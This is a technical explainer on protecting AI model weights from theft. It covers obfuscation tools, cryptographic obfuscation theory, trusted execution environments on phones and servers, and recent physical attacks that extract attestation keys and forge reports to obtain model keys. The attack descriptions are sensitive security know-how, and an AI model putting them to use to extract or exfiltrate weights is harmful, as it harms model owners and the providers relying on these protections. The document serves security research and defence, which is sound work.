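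## Obfuscation: hiding how a model works without changing what it computes

Anyone who has a copy of an obfuscated model can run it as it is, whereas an encrypted model won't run until someone supplies the key. The developer's tool may make thousands of random choices while rewriting the model, but the result still works if the developer throws away the record of those choices. There is therefore no key for an intruder to find or for the developer to revoke.

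### Two networks with the same answers

Many neural networks use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input and two relu units:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(2x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

An obfuscation tool could replace it with

$$y = 0.25\,\mathrm{relu}(-4x) + 6\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$$

For an input of 2, the first network gives 3 × 4 + 0 = 12 and the second gives 0 + 6 × 2 = 12. For an input of -2, both give 2. They agree on every input because both compute $6x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when it is negative.

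The tool made two kinds of change. It swapped the order of the units, which makes no difference to a sum. It also rescaled them, using the fact that for any positive number $a$,

$$\mathrm{relu}(az) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$$

Halving the inner weight of the first unit, 3 relu(2x), and doubling its outer weight gives 6 relu(x), which has the same output. The second unit's inner weight is multiplied by 4 and its outer weight is divided by 4. A layer of $n$ units can be arranged in $n!$ orders, and each unit can be rescaled by any positive factor, so a large network has infinitely many equivalents of this kind.

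Every number in the second file differs from the one at the same position in the first, but the second network runs just as fast and gives the same answers. It also has the same gradient with respect to its input, 6 for positive inputs and -1 for negative ones, so an attack that uses gradients to find adversarial examples works equally well on either network.

The gradients with respect to the weights do differ. When $x$ is positive, slightly raising the outer weight 3 in the first network changes $y$ by $2x$ times the increase, whereas raising the 6 in the second changes it by $x$ times the increase. Retraining the two networks with the same settings would therefore change their outputs differently. A thief can remove this difference by rescaling every unit until its inner weight is 1 or -1 and then sorting the units, which turns both networks into 6 relu(x) + relu(-x).

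Real obfuscation tools disguise a model in more elaborate ways that are harder to undo. But a thief who only wants to use the model doesn't have to undo them, so obfuscation may not prevent reuse even when it makes the model hard to understand.

### Disguising a phone model

Much of the work on obfuscating models concerns phone apps. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, presented a tool that disguises TensorFlow Lite models in five ways. (Mingyi Zhou also led the work on REOM, the tool that makes such models trainable again.)

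The tool renames each layer with a random string, so a layer called "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu". It moves the weights out of the model file and into the code of the library that runs the model. It also writes false sizes for the layers' outputs into the file, adds connections that carry nothing, and inserts dummy layers. The app ships with this modified library, which ignores the misleading parts of the file.

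In tests of ten models on 1,000 random inputs, the obfuscated versions gave exactly the same answers as the originals. They took about 1 per cent more time and 20 per cent more memory. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes because they no longer held the weights, but the library grew by more than they shrank, so the total size increased by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes.

The false connections and dummy layers are meant to stop attackers from identifying an app's model by finding a public one with a similar structure. With 30 of each, the average similarity between an obfuscated model and its original fell to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some pairs of different models in the test set were at least that similar, so the true match would not stand out. The obfuscation worked less well on the largest model, MiDaS, which still scored 0.92.

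Later tools also move the weights. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), for example, describes writing them into the library as constants, so reading them requires reverse-engineering the compiled library. That is harder than opening a model file in a standard format, but the app still has to use the weights when it runs.

### Watching the disguised model run

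A year after ModelObfuscator, several of the same researchers broke it. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack tool, DLModelExplorer, that bypasses most of the obfuscation in the file by observing the model while it runs. Whatever a layer is called, the library has to find the right code for it and supply that code with the correct weights, and the tool can record the weights at that moment.

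To find the dummy layers, the tool makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer is a dummy. The tool then uses each remaining layer's inputs and outputs to identify what it does. The process took 5 to 20 minutes per model and recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights.

Some obfuscation does depend on a secret. Zhou and colleagues describe a feature of MindSpore, an AI framework, that changes the model's calculations and requires an extra input to correct them. This is closer to encryption, and it has the same weakness as storing a decryption key in the app, because the app has to supply the extra input.

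The researchers developed DynaMO to defend against their own attack. It keeps ModelObfuscator's disguises and adds the kind of rescaling used in the two small networks. DynaMO multiplies one layer's weights by $a$ and builds the matching division by $a$ into the weights of a later layer, chosen at random from those where this will work. An observer sees only ordinary layers with ordinary-looking weights. If the division were a separate step before the next layer, the observer would notice it, read off $a$ and recover the original weights.

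Many phone models use a version of relu that also caps its output at 6, and DynaMO only scales values down before such a cap. Scaling up could give wrong results. If the true value before the cap is 4 and DynaMO doubled it to 8, the cap would cut it to 6, and halving it later would give 3 instead of 4. Scaling down is safe as long as the model applies the cap again after scaling back up. A true value of 8 becomes 4, passes under the cap, doubles back to 8 and is then cut to 6, as it should be.

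The dummy layers can also do some of the rescaling. If a dummy layer multiplies its input by a number required for the correct output, removing that layer changes the output, so the attack's test for dummies no longer works.

The researchers ran DLModelExplorer on the same ten models with and without the new protection.

| What the attack recovered | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights matching the original | 98.76% | 52.52% |
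| Layers correctly sorted into real and dummy | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Layer types correctly identified | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Similarity to the original structure | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The second row makes the attack look more successful than it was, because against DynaMO the attack labelled almost every layer as real and identified only 0.5 per cent of the dummy layers.

Models protected with DynaMO used an average of 74.8 megabytes of memory, 28.1 per cent more than the 58.4 megabytes used by unprotected models. Most of the increase came from the older obfuscation methods, since models protected with ModelObfuscator alone used 72.8 megabytes. On a phone, models protected with DynaMO took about 1 per cent longer to run.

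Zhou and colleagues counted a weight as extracted only if it matched the original to within 0.0001. By that test, someone who copied the second small network perfectly would have extracted none of the first, even though the two networks compute the same thing. The 52.52 per cent therefore measures how many of the original weights the attack found, and does not show that a model rebuilt from the recorded numbers would fail.

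A rebuilt model might well fail for other reasons, since the attack misidentified many of the layers. But an attacker could take the disguised file and its library and run them as they are, without rebuilding the model.

The researchers tested DynaMO against the attack it was designed to stop, but did not report testing it against a version of that attack adapted to the new defence. An adapted attack might look for layers that only multiply by a constant, or rescale all the layers to a standard form before comparing them. It is unknown how well either method would work on these ten models. The researchers also did not test DynaMO against side-channel attacks. They expect it to be weak against these because a disguised model uses the phone's resources in much the same way as the original.

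### Turning the model into native code

A developer can also remove the model file. According to Huang and colleagues, a third tool from Zhou's group, CustomDLCoder, generates C or C++ code that performs the model's calculations directly. The developer compiles this into native code (machine instructions), so an attacker who searches the app for files in known model formats will find none.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues list CustomDLCoder among the defences against both model theft and reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to find out how it works. It should be more effective against reverse engineering than against theft, because the weights are still in the app and another program may be able to call the compiled code without anyone understanding it.

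Native code is also less obscure than it looks, because compilers translate the same kind of layer into similar patterns of instructions. REDLC, the tool that recovers trainable models from compiled ones, relies on these patterns. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) cites other tools, including DnD, a 2022 decompiler that translates a neural network's machine instructions back into a more readable form, and NEUROSCOPE, a 2025 tool that analyses neural networks as they run.

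Developers have responded by obfuscating the arithmetic itself. "MBA" stands for mixed Boolean-arithmetic, a way of rewriting simple sums as combinations of arithmetic and logic. For whole numbers,

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2(x \land y)$$

where $\oplus$ marks the binary digits in which the two numbers differ and $\land$ marks those where both have a 1. With 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. A tool can apply such rules repeatedly until one addition fills a page. The rule above doesn't work directly on floating-point numbers, the format that most networks use for fractions, so protecting them needs further methods.

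Each extra operation also takes time, and a large network performs billions of additions for each answer. Developers can disguise a few important calculations this way without slowing the model too much, but probably not all of them.

### Scrambling accelerator memory

On a server, an attacker may try to read accelerator memory from outside the serving program. Jain and colleagues proposed CloakLM for this situation. It scrambles where the model's weights sit in memory and how they get there, without changing the model's calculations. It adds about 300 lines of code to vLLM and PyTorch and needs no special hardware.

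CloakLM has three defenses. The first fills the spare capacity of the link between the main processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows anyone copying memory over that link. The second loads the model's layers in a random order and gives them random addresses, so someone recording the traffic can't assume the first data to arrive belongs to the first layer. The third scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages and can reshuffle them while the model is in service.

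Jain and colleagues tested these against TunnelS, which copies GPU memory, and an emulated version of Hermes, which records traffic on the link.

| Protection | Result without it | Result with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra traffic | 48 gigabytes copied in about 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes | 9.1 seconds more to load an eight-billion-weight model |
| Random layer order | Rebuilt two-class classifier about 90% accurate | About 50%, no better than guessing | None measured |
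| Scattered pages | 11 gigabytes rebuilt in about eight hours | Could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time | About 1.5 seconds per GPU for each shuffle |

With Llama 3.1 8B, scattering the pages reduced the share of address ranges on neighbouring physical pages from 91 to 2.4 per cent. The attack can therefore join far fewer pages before it tries different orders. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways if none of them are joined.

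CloakLM did not measurably slow the model's answers once the model had loaded. Reshuffling while the model is running interrupts its answers, but overall performance stayed stable when the researchers reshuffled once every 1,500 model steps. Repeated shuffles are meant for an attacker who keeps watching the memory and could otherwise combine what they see at different times. If the attacker copies the memory only once, a single shuffle at the start is enough.

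CloakLM protects against other tenants on rented hardware and people with physical access, who see raw bytes without the serving software's record of page locations. It doesn't protect against anyone who takes over the serving machine's operating system, virtual machine manager or firmware, or who can read that record or change the programs running on the GPU. Jain and colleagues accept that such attackers can defeat any defence based only on layout.

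Scattering the weights across memory pages does not protect them in most server breaches, because an intruder with administrator rights on the serving machine can look up where each page is, as the serving program does, and read the weights in order.

CloakLM is a partial exception to the rule that obfuscation has no secret, because its defence depends on keeping the record of page locations from the attacker. The serving program needs this record to find the weights. But the weights in the scattered pages are unencrypted, and at two bytes per weight, a single page holds about a million of them in their original order.

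An attacker might use those numbers to work out which pages belong together. Trying every order of 32 pages would take far too long if the attacker learned nothing until all of them were right. But if some test could show whether one page was in its correct place, the attacker could try up to 32 pages for the first position, 31 for the second and so on, for at most 528 tries. A 16-gigabyte model has about 8,000 pages, which would need up to about 32 million tries, and a computer could easily make that many.

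Such a test might be easy to find if the stolen model were a retrained version of a public one, since the attacker could compare each page with the public weights. Finding one could be much harder if the model were unrelated to any public one. Jain and colleagues did not report testing such an attack, and they say determined attackers may eventually find a way around the defence.

The CloakLM paper describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". By its own standard, CloakLM succeeds if rebuilding the model from raw memory takes more effort than training an equivalent one from scratch. The tests don't establish this, because they show only that one brute-force method did not succeed within eight hours, whereas training a large language model takes months. CloakLM is still useful to a provider on rented hardware because it stops the published attacks and adds little overhead.

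### Does a running model have to give itself away?

DLModelExplorer succeeded because the disguised model had to use its real weights at some point. Huang and colleagues generalize this into an argument against model obfuscation. An obfuscated model has to give the same answers as the original, so the machine must combine the disguised parts into the original function each time the model runs. Someone who can observe the run can record the computation and use it to recover the model's weights, its structure or the purpose of its layers.

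This works well against ModelObfuscator, but it has limits as a general rule, because a model can run correctly without revealing its original weights. In the second small network, the numbers 2 and 3 never appear, so an observer cannot tell that the developer started with them rather than with 1 and 6. This hardly matters to most thieves, who only need weights that work. It matters more to someone who wants to learn how the developer built the model.

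The argument also holds only if the attacker can observe the run closely. A phone's owner or an ordinary server's administrator can do this, but CloakLM's attackers cannot. Even a close observer sees only what the model does with the inputs they try. Some language models use only part of their weights for each token, so a few short runs could miss much of the model.

Someone who can record a calculation may still not understand it. Homomorphic encryption can hide a calculation from an observer of the server, but someone then needs a key to read the answer. Theoretical cryptographers study whether a program could hide its workings equally well and still give readable answers to anyone who runs it.

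### The impossibility theorem

The natural standard for perfect obfuscation is that a copy of the obfuscated program reveals nothing a person couldn't learn from closed-box access to the original, which means sending it inputs and reading the outputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

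The core of the proof uses two programs. The first contains a secret password and a secret reply. It returns the reply if its input is the password and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password and outputs whether the result is the reply.

Someone with the code of both programs can give the first to the second, which will report a match. If the first were a dud that always returned zero, the second would report no match. So they can tell the real program from a dud in one step, without knowing the password.

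Someone with closed-box access can't do this. They can send inputs to the first program, but they will practically never guess the password if it is 128 bits long, and every other input returns zero. They also don't have the first program's code to give to the second. Someone who has the code can still do it after obfuscation, because the obfuscated first program still returns the right reply and the second program only has to run it.

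Combining the two programs produces one that no method can obfuscate to the closed-box standard. Barak and his co-authors also extended the proof to circuits, which are fixed networks of simple operations and can't take a complete description of themselves as input. A neural network of fixed size is closer to a circuit than to an ordinary program.

The 2001 theorem's proof uses programs specially designed to leak a secret to anyone who has their code. An image classifier isn't designed that way, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a given neural network can be hidden. Some simple programs can be hidden well. For instance, a login system can store a scrambled version of a password that lets it check guesses but makes a strong password impractical to recover. Nobody has shown that a useful neural network can be hidden as thoroughly.

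### A weaker guarantee

Barak and his co-authors also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. A method meets this standard if, for any two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, nobody can tell in any practical amount of time which of the two an obfuscated version came from.

The two small networks are such a pair. After indistinguishability obfuscation, an attacker could not work out whether the developer had started with 3 relu(2x) + relu(-x) or with the rewritten version. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything the two have in common, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the obfuscated program and running it.

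For years it was unclear whether even this weaker standard could be met. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021), Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to meet it in principle, if several established cryptographic assumptions hold. Known constructions are still far too slow for a program the size of a modern neural network.

If provably secure obfuscation methods ever became fast enough, a developer might use them to give away a model that works only with permission. In one such design, people could copy the model but would need a fresh token from the owner for each input to get good answers. Cheng and colleagues, who consider this design, say that ordinary obfuscation offers no provable protection for the token check. They state a theorem that indistinguishability obfuscation, if it exists for such models, would make the design secure, provided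 that nobody can forge the tokens.

The owner would also have to ration the tokens, because a person can train an imitation on the answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate how many answers this takes. Under their assumptions, an imitator can succeed with about

$$N = C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, where $d$ measures how complex the model's family is, $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error that the imitator will accept, $\delta$ is the chance of failure and $C$ is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers. The formula doesn't include the computing time needed to train the imitation, which may be the larger obstacle.

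A provider that hosts its model can limit $N$ by limiting how many queries each account can make. Without tokens, someone who steals a copy, even a perfectly obfuscated one, can compute as many answers as they have time for.

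## Running models in hardware-isolated memory

Administrators can normally read the memory of every program on a machine, so encryption and obfuscation do little to protect a running model from them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to block that access. The processor sets aside memory for approved code and stops everything else, including the operating system, from reading it. The processor still has to decrypt the weights to use them, but it does so only inside that memory.

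Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. For a model on rented hardware, a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD secures it, and the model's owner controls the weights.

### How a TEE receives a model

The owner stores the model encrypted and releases the key only after checking what the TEE is running. On a server, this usually takes five steps.

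1. The processor loads the serving program into isolated memory and measures it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the program.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in isolated memory, can decrypt it.
3. The hardware produces an attestation report and signs it with an attestation key.
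4. The owner's key service checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement is on its list of approved programs.
5. The service encrypts the model's data key with the program's public key and sends it. The program decrypts the data key, then the weights.

In simplified form, the report and its signature are

$$R = (m, v, n, p), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_A(R)$$

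where $m$ is the measurement, $v$ identifies the chip and its firmware version, $n$ is a random number that the key service has just chosen, $p$ is the program's public key and $A$ is the attestation key. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report. Because the signature covers $p$, an intruder can't swap in their own public key and receive the data key instead.

An intruder who controls the operating system can intercept all these messages without learning the weights. If they change the serving program so that it copies the weights out, $m$ changes and the key service refuses the request. An ordinary key-management service would release the key to anyone with the serving machine's credential, but this one also requires the correct $m$.

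A credential for editing the list of approved programs would be much more useful to a thief, who could add a program of their own. Changes to that list, like direct access to the weights, should therefore need two people's approval.

### What the owner still has to trust

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to keep the machine's administrator and any code running outside it out of its isolated memory. It does not stop a user from training an imitation on the model's answers.

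A TEE also doesn't help if an intruder takes over the serving program, for example by sending a request that exploits a flaw in it. The intruder's code would then run inside the TEE, with access to the decrypted weights. The measurement would still match, because the processor took it when the program loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for servers, warns that attestation proves which code was loaded but not that the code is correct.

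The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. On AMD's system, the owner has to trust the processor, its firmware and the ciphers it uses, but does not have to trust the cloud company's software, network or storage.

Server TEEs protect only partly against physical access. They encrypt main memory, so someone who pulls out a memory module and reads it elsewhere gets ciphertext. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that Intel and AMD explicitly exclude active tampering with the hardware, such as placing a device on the memory connection.

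### TZ-LLM and ASGARD on phones

Many phones already have a trusted execution environment (TEE) called TrustZone, which divides the processor and memory into an ordinary side and a secure side. Phone makers use the secure side for small jobs such as managing keys. It typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that speeds up AI models.

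*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs whole language models in a phone's hardware-isolated memory. The model is stored on the phone, encrypted with a key that only the secure side can unlock. When the user enters a prompt, the secure side takes memory from the ordinary side and starts loading the model. While it computes the early layers, it loads and decrypts the later ones. It can keep some layers for the next prompt, and it wipes any memory before returning it.

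The secure and ordinary sides take turns using the NPU. The ordinary side's driver, the software that operates the NPU, has an estimated 60,000 lines of code. If the whole driver ran on the secure side, a flaw in any line could expose the model, so Wang and colleagues moved only about 1,000 lines there. The ordinary driver still schedules the work, but the secure driver checks and launches each job.

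In tests on a small computer board, TZ-LLM ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. It took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage for each prompt. It then generated text 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly than that system.

The first comparison favours TZ-LLM, because an unprotected app can keep its model in memory between prompts. The reported overhead was as high as 8.5 times against a system that did this. It was 13.0 to 18.9 per cent with prompts of 512 tokens, because the weights loaded while the processor worked on the prompt. Users would therefore notice the delay most in short exchanges, unless the phone had enough spare memory to keep part of the model loaded.

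Without these techniques, TrustZone would be impractical for a model of this size. In one example, a simple version without the NPU took 164 seconds just to process a 512-token prompt with the eight-billion-weight model.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs the model in an isolated virtual machine. A small hypervisor, the program that controls virtual machines, stops the phone's main operating system from reading the model's memory. It also gives the virtual machine direct use of the NPU and resets the NPU before anything else can use it, so no data is left behind.

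The first time the virtual machine starts, it attests itself to the developer's server, which sends the model over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine then stores the model encrypted with a key that only it can obtain, so later starts don't need another download. The virtual machine won't start on a phone whose owner has unlocked it to install other system software. An app on the ordinary side can send inputs to the model but gets only the answer, without the confidence scores that would help someone imitate the model.

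On six small networks for images and text, ASGARD ran between 1.36 per cent faster and 6.07 per cent slower than unprotected inference. The speed-up came from reorganising the work so that the virtual machine returned control to the main system less often. These networks are far smaller than Llama, so the figures don't show that ASGARD would beat TZ-LLM on a language model.

Either system should stop the memory-copying tools that took decrypted models from Android apps, because those tools run on the ordinary side. Neither system addresses side channels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software on the ordinary side can see the size of each table of weights and how long each NPU job takes, which could reveal a model's structure but not its weights.

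### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

On servers, Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, and encrypt its memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. An operator can therefore run existing serving software in one without splitting it into trusted and untrusted parts.

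A confidential virtual machine protects only data on the main processor's side. If it sends decrypted weights to an ordinary GPU, someone can read them from the link or from the GPU's memory. A confidential GPU produces its own attestation report and blocks the host from reading its protected memory, and it and the main processor encrypt the data they send each other.

A GPU could protect weights in its own memory by encrypting them or by blocking outside reads. Either method should stop an administrator, but if the memory isn't encrypted, someone who physically reached its connections would find the weights in plaintext. Those connections are hard to reach on a data-centre GPU, whereas a server's main memory comes in modules that are easy to unplug.

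*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites a slowdown of under 7 per cent for isolation hardware, which is close to the TZ-LLM and ASGARD figures for computation alone. Loading a protected model may add much more delay, but this matters less on a server, which loads its model once and then answers requests for days, than on a phone, which may have to reload it for each conversation.

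### Why equal ciphertexts leak information

Current server TEEs encrypt main memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the key $k$, the memory address $a$ and the data $d$:

$$c = E_k(a, d)$$

Writing the same data to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext twice.

Suppose a program writes the secret 1011 to a single address, one digit at a time, and the ciphertexts are, for example, 83, 27, 83 and 83. An observer without the key can't decrypt them, but can see that the second digit differs from the other three, so only two of the 16 possible secrets fit, 1011 and 0100. If the observer has ever seen the program write a known digit to that address, they can tell which of the two is right.

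The processor could prevent this by mixing in a value $r$ that changes with every write:

$$c = E_k(a, r, d)$$

The four ciphertexts might then be 83, 27, 61 and 40, which don't reveal which digits match. But the processor has to keep track of $r$, which takes space and time. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers used changing values. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The 512 megabytes available under the stronger design would have been far too little for a model with eight billion weights.

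Weights are a poor target for this kind of observation. The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights, and an observer could recognise a block only if they had already seen the same eight numbers at the same address.

Cryptographic keys are more exposed because software often uses them in small pieces. A signing program might split a 256-bit key into 64 pieces of four bits and use each piece to choose one of 16 entries in a table. An attacker who learns to recognise the 16 entries can work out the key piece by piece, without having to guess all of it at once. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an Intel attestation key while it was being used to sign a single report.

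### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Researchers disclosed three physical attacks on server trusted execution environments (TEEs) in autumn 2025. Each uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Memory type | TEEs affected | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records encrypted traffic | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 |
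| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted traffic | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The WireTap attack recovers secrets by identifying repeated ciphertexts. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail, by some of the same researchers, extended the method to DDR5, the memory used in newer servers. It also worked on AMD processors that hide ciphertext from the host's software, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the memory connection.

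Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as unprotected. According to Intel, this gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The attacker could therefore read a model's weights there directly, without having to recognise repeated blocks.

The low prices matter because TEE users had dismissed such attacks as expensive laboratory work. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, and they say a hobbyist could build it.

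Besides the equipment, the TEE.fail attack required both physical access to the server and administrator rights on it. The researchers used their control of the operating system to steer the isolated code while they recorded its memory traffic.

### Passing off a false machine as a real one

Someone who steals an attestation key $A$ can forge the report $R$. They fill in the measurement of an approved program and the details of an up-to-date chip, add the random number from the key service, and include their own public key as $p$. The signature is valid because the key is genuine.

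The key service's checks pass, so it sends the model's data key in an encrypted form that the attacker can decrypt. The attacker then uses the key to decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer and has a clear-box copy of the model. The attack doesn't require running the approved program or breaking the cipher that protects the model file.

If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker can also buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to request the model. Physical security at the owner's data centre doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to go there.

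Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar deception with GPUs. Using a subverted Intel attestation, they passed off a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as coming from their own machine. They then passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running a notebook tool and a language-model interface with no TEE protection. They report that they didn't have to extract anything from the GPU. The deception worked because the check didn't establish that the GPU and the main processor were in the same machine.

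The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key in their TEEs. They broke into the TEE on one machine and obtained the key for the whole network. A provider that gives every serving machine the same model key takes a similar risk, because a thief needs to break into only one of them.

### What the manufacturers can fix

AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside the scope of their TEEs' protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Intel said it would not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, a standard identifier for a security flaw, and cited a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change that position.

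The manufacturers are right that they had published these limits. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever operates the machine, and that operator usually has physical access. For those customers, the published limits rule out protection against physical attacks by one of the main people they wanted protection from.

New software can block some TEE attacks. BadRAM, disclosed in 2024, made two addresses lead to the same memory, as Battering RAM does. AMD's current firmware checks for this when the machine starts, and its attestation reports show that the check has finished. Battering RAM gets past such a check because its interposer behaves normally at startup and begins redirecting addresses later.

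According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates could not prevent the attack. Intel says that an integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks that redirect addresses. The mode is meant to detect changes to memory, so it should do little against WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. Fixing the repeated ciphertexts would therefore require new processors.

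*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack ran code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, then used weak access controls to read the secret seed from which its attestation keys are derived. Both flaws are in one generation's implementation, whereas deterministic encryption is part of the design of several manufacturers' TEEs. Even if an update closes the route to the seed, a seed that has already been stolen remains compromised, so a chip may prove that it is up to date and still be insecure, as the paper's title suggests.

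### A data centre, a rented rack and a phone

In a guarded data centre, a TEE protects a model well against an intruder who gains administrator rights over the network. To use one of the 2025 attacks on the provider's own machines, the intruder would also need someone inside the building to open a server and fit an interposer. Cameras and two-person rules make that harder. The key service must also accept only the provider's own machines, because otherwise an attacker can use a server from somewhere else.

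The operator of a rented rack can have both administrator rights and physical access. A TEE still stops an operator who only looks through customers' memory, and other customers who break into the host software, but it doesn't reliably stop an operator who is willing to tamper with the server. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company wouldn't risk its reputation by tampering. This is plausible for the company but less so for a bribed technician, and the argument is also weaker for a small or anonymous operator with little reputation to lose.

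A phone's owner has unlimited time with the hardware. TZ-LLM and ASGARD are designed to withstand an owner who takes over the operating system, but neither claims to stop physical attacks. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who managed to read a phone's memory chips would find the weights in plaintext. The 2025 interposers fit removable server modules and wouldn't work unchanged on a phone. But a popular app may put the same model on millions of phones, and the model would leak if just one owner extracted and shared it.

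Moon and colleagues suggest moving ASGARD to Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which would encrypt the model's memory. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that no production hardware for this architecture was available at the time of writing, and ran the tests for it on an emulator.

### Tying a machine to a known owner

Ordinary attestation identifies the code and the chip but not the chip's location. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 add evidence about who controls the machine.

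Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with one from the host machine's trusted platform module (TPM). The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so a matching pair of reports shows that the protected virtual machine is running on that provider's hardware. They built this for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's system lacked some of the runtime measurements that their method needs.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. When a machine requests a model key, the key service checks the usual attestation report, then looks for a certificate that the right organisation signed for that processor's identifier.

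An attestation key stolen from a machine outside the organisation doesn't defeat this check. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to its processor, and the organisation never signed a certificate for that processor. The thief would need a key from one of the organisation's own machines.

TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check, which Sakurai contrasts with the 300 to 550 milliseconds the TPM-based system needs to produce its TPM report. The difference would hardly matter to a model server, which attests itself at startup and spends many seconds loading weights. TEE Anchor's more important advantages are that it works with several manufacturers' TEEs and doesn't rely on TPMs, which have had security flaws of their own.

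Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign a certificate for it, much as TEE Anchor does. AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own attestation key, and a report signed with that key shows which provider's machine produced the report.

A provider that runs models only on its own servers could use a simpler method, which Chuang and colleagues describe. It can list the processors it has installed and refuse keys to all others.

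These methods show who registered a machine but not where it is now. If a provider sells an old server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer can extract the attestation key and request models as if the machine were still in the data centre. Sakurai includes a revocation list for this reason, but its threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. The model's owner must therefore trust the organisation to guard its servers and keep the list current.

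## Keeping only part of a model secret

On many devices the main processor has a TEE but the graphics chip does not, so a model that runs entirely inside the TEE can't use the faster chip. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times. TZ-LLM avoids most of the slowdown by giving the TEE control of the accelerator, but few devices are set up that way.

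Developers have therefore tried exposing most of a model and withholding a small part that the rest needs. Some keep selected layers in a TEE, or disguise the exposed weights and keep the factors that undo the disguise there. Others change the weights so that the model gives poor answers without a key. In either case, a thief can copy nearly everything, so the protection depends on how hard the missing part is to replace.

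### DarkneTZ and ShadowNet

DarkneTZ, published in 2020, keeps the layers nearest the output in the TEE. Ordinary hardware runs the earlier layers with plaintext weights and passes the results into the TEE, which runs the remaining layers. The device's owner can see the model's output but not the weights of the last layers.

ShadowNet, published in 2023, runs all the heavy layers on the GPU with disguised weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. The developer gives the GPU the number 15 instead, and the TEE stores the factor of 5. For an input of 2, the GPU returns 30, and the TEE divides by 5 to get 6. ShadowNet rescales and shuffles whole tables of weights in roughly this way, with some extra masking. The TEE keeps the factors and the original order, and runs the steps between the heavy layers, such as relu.

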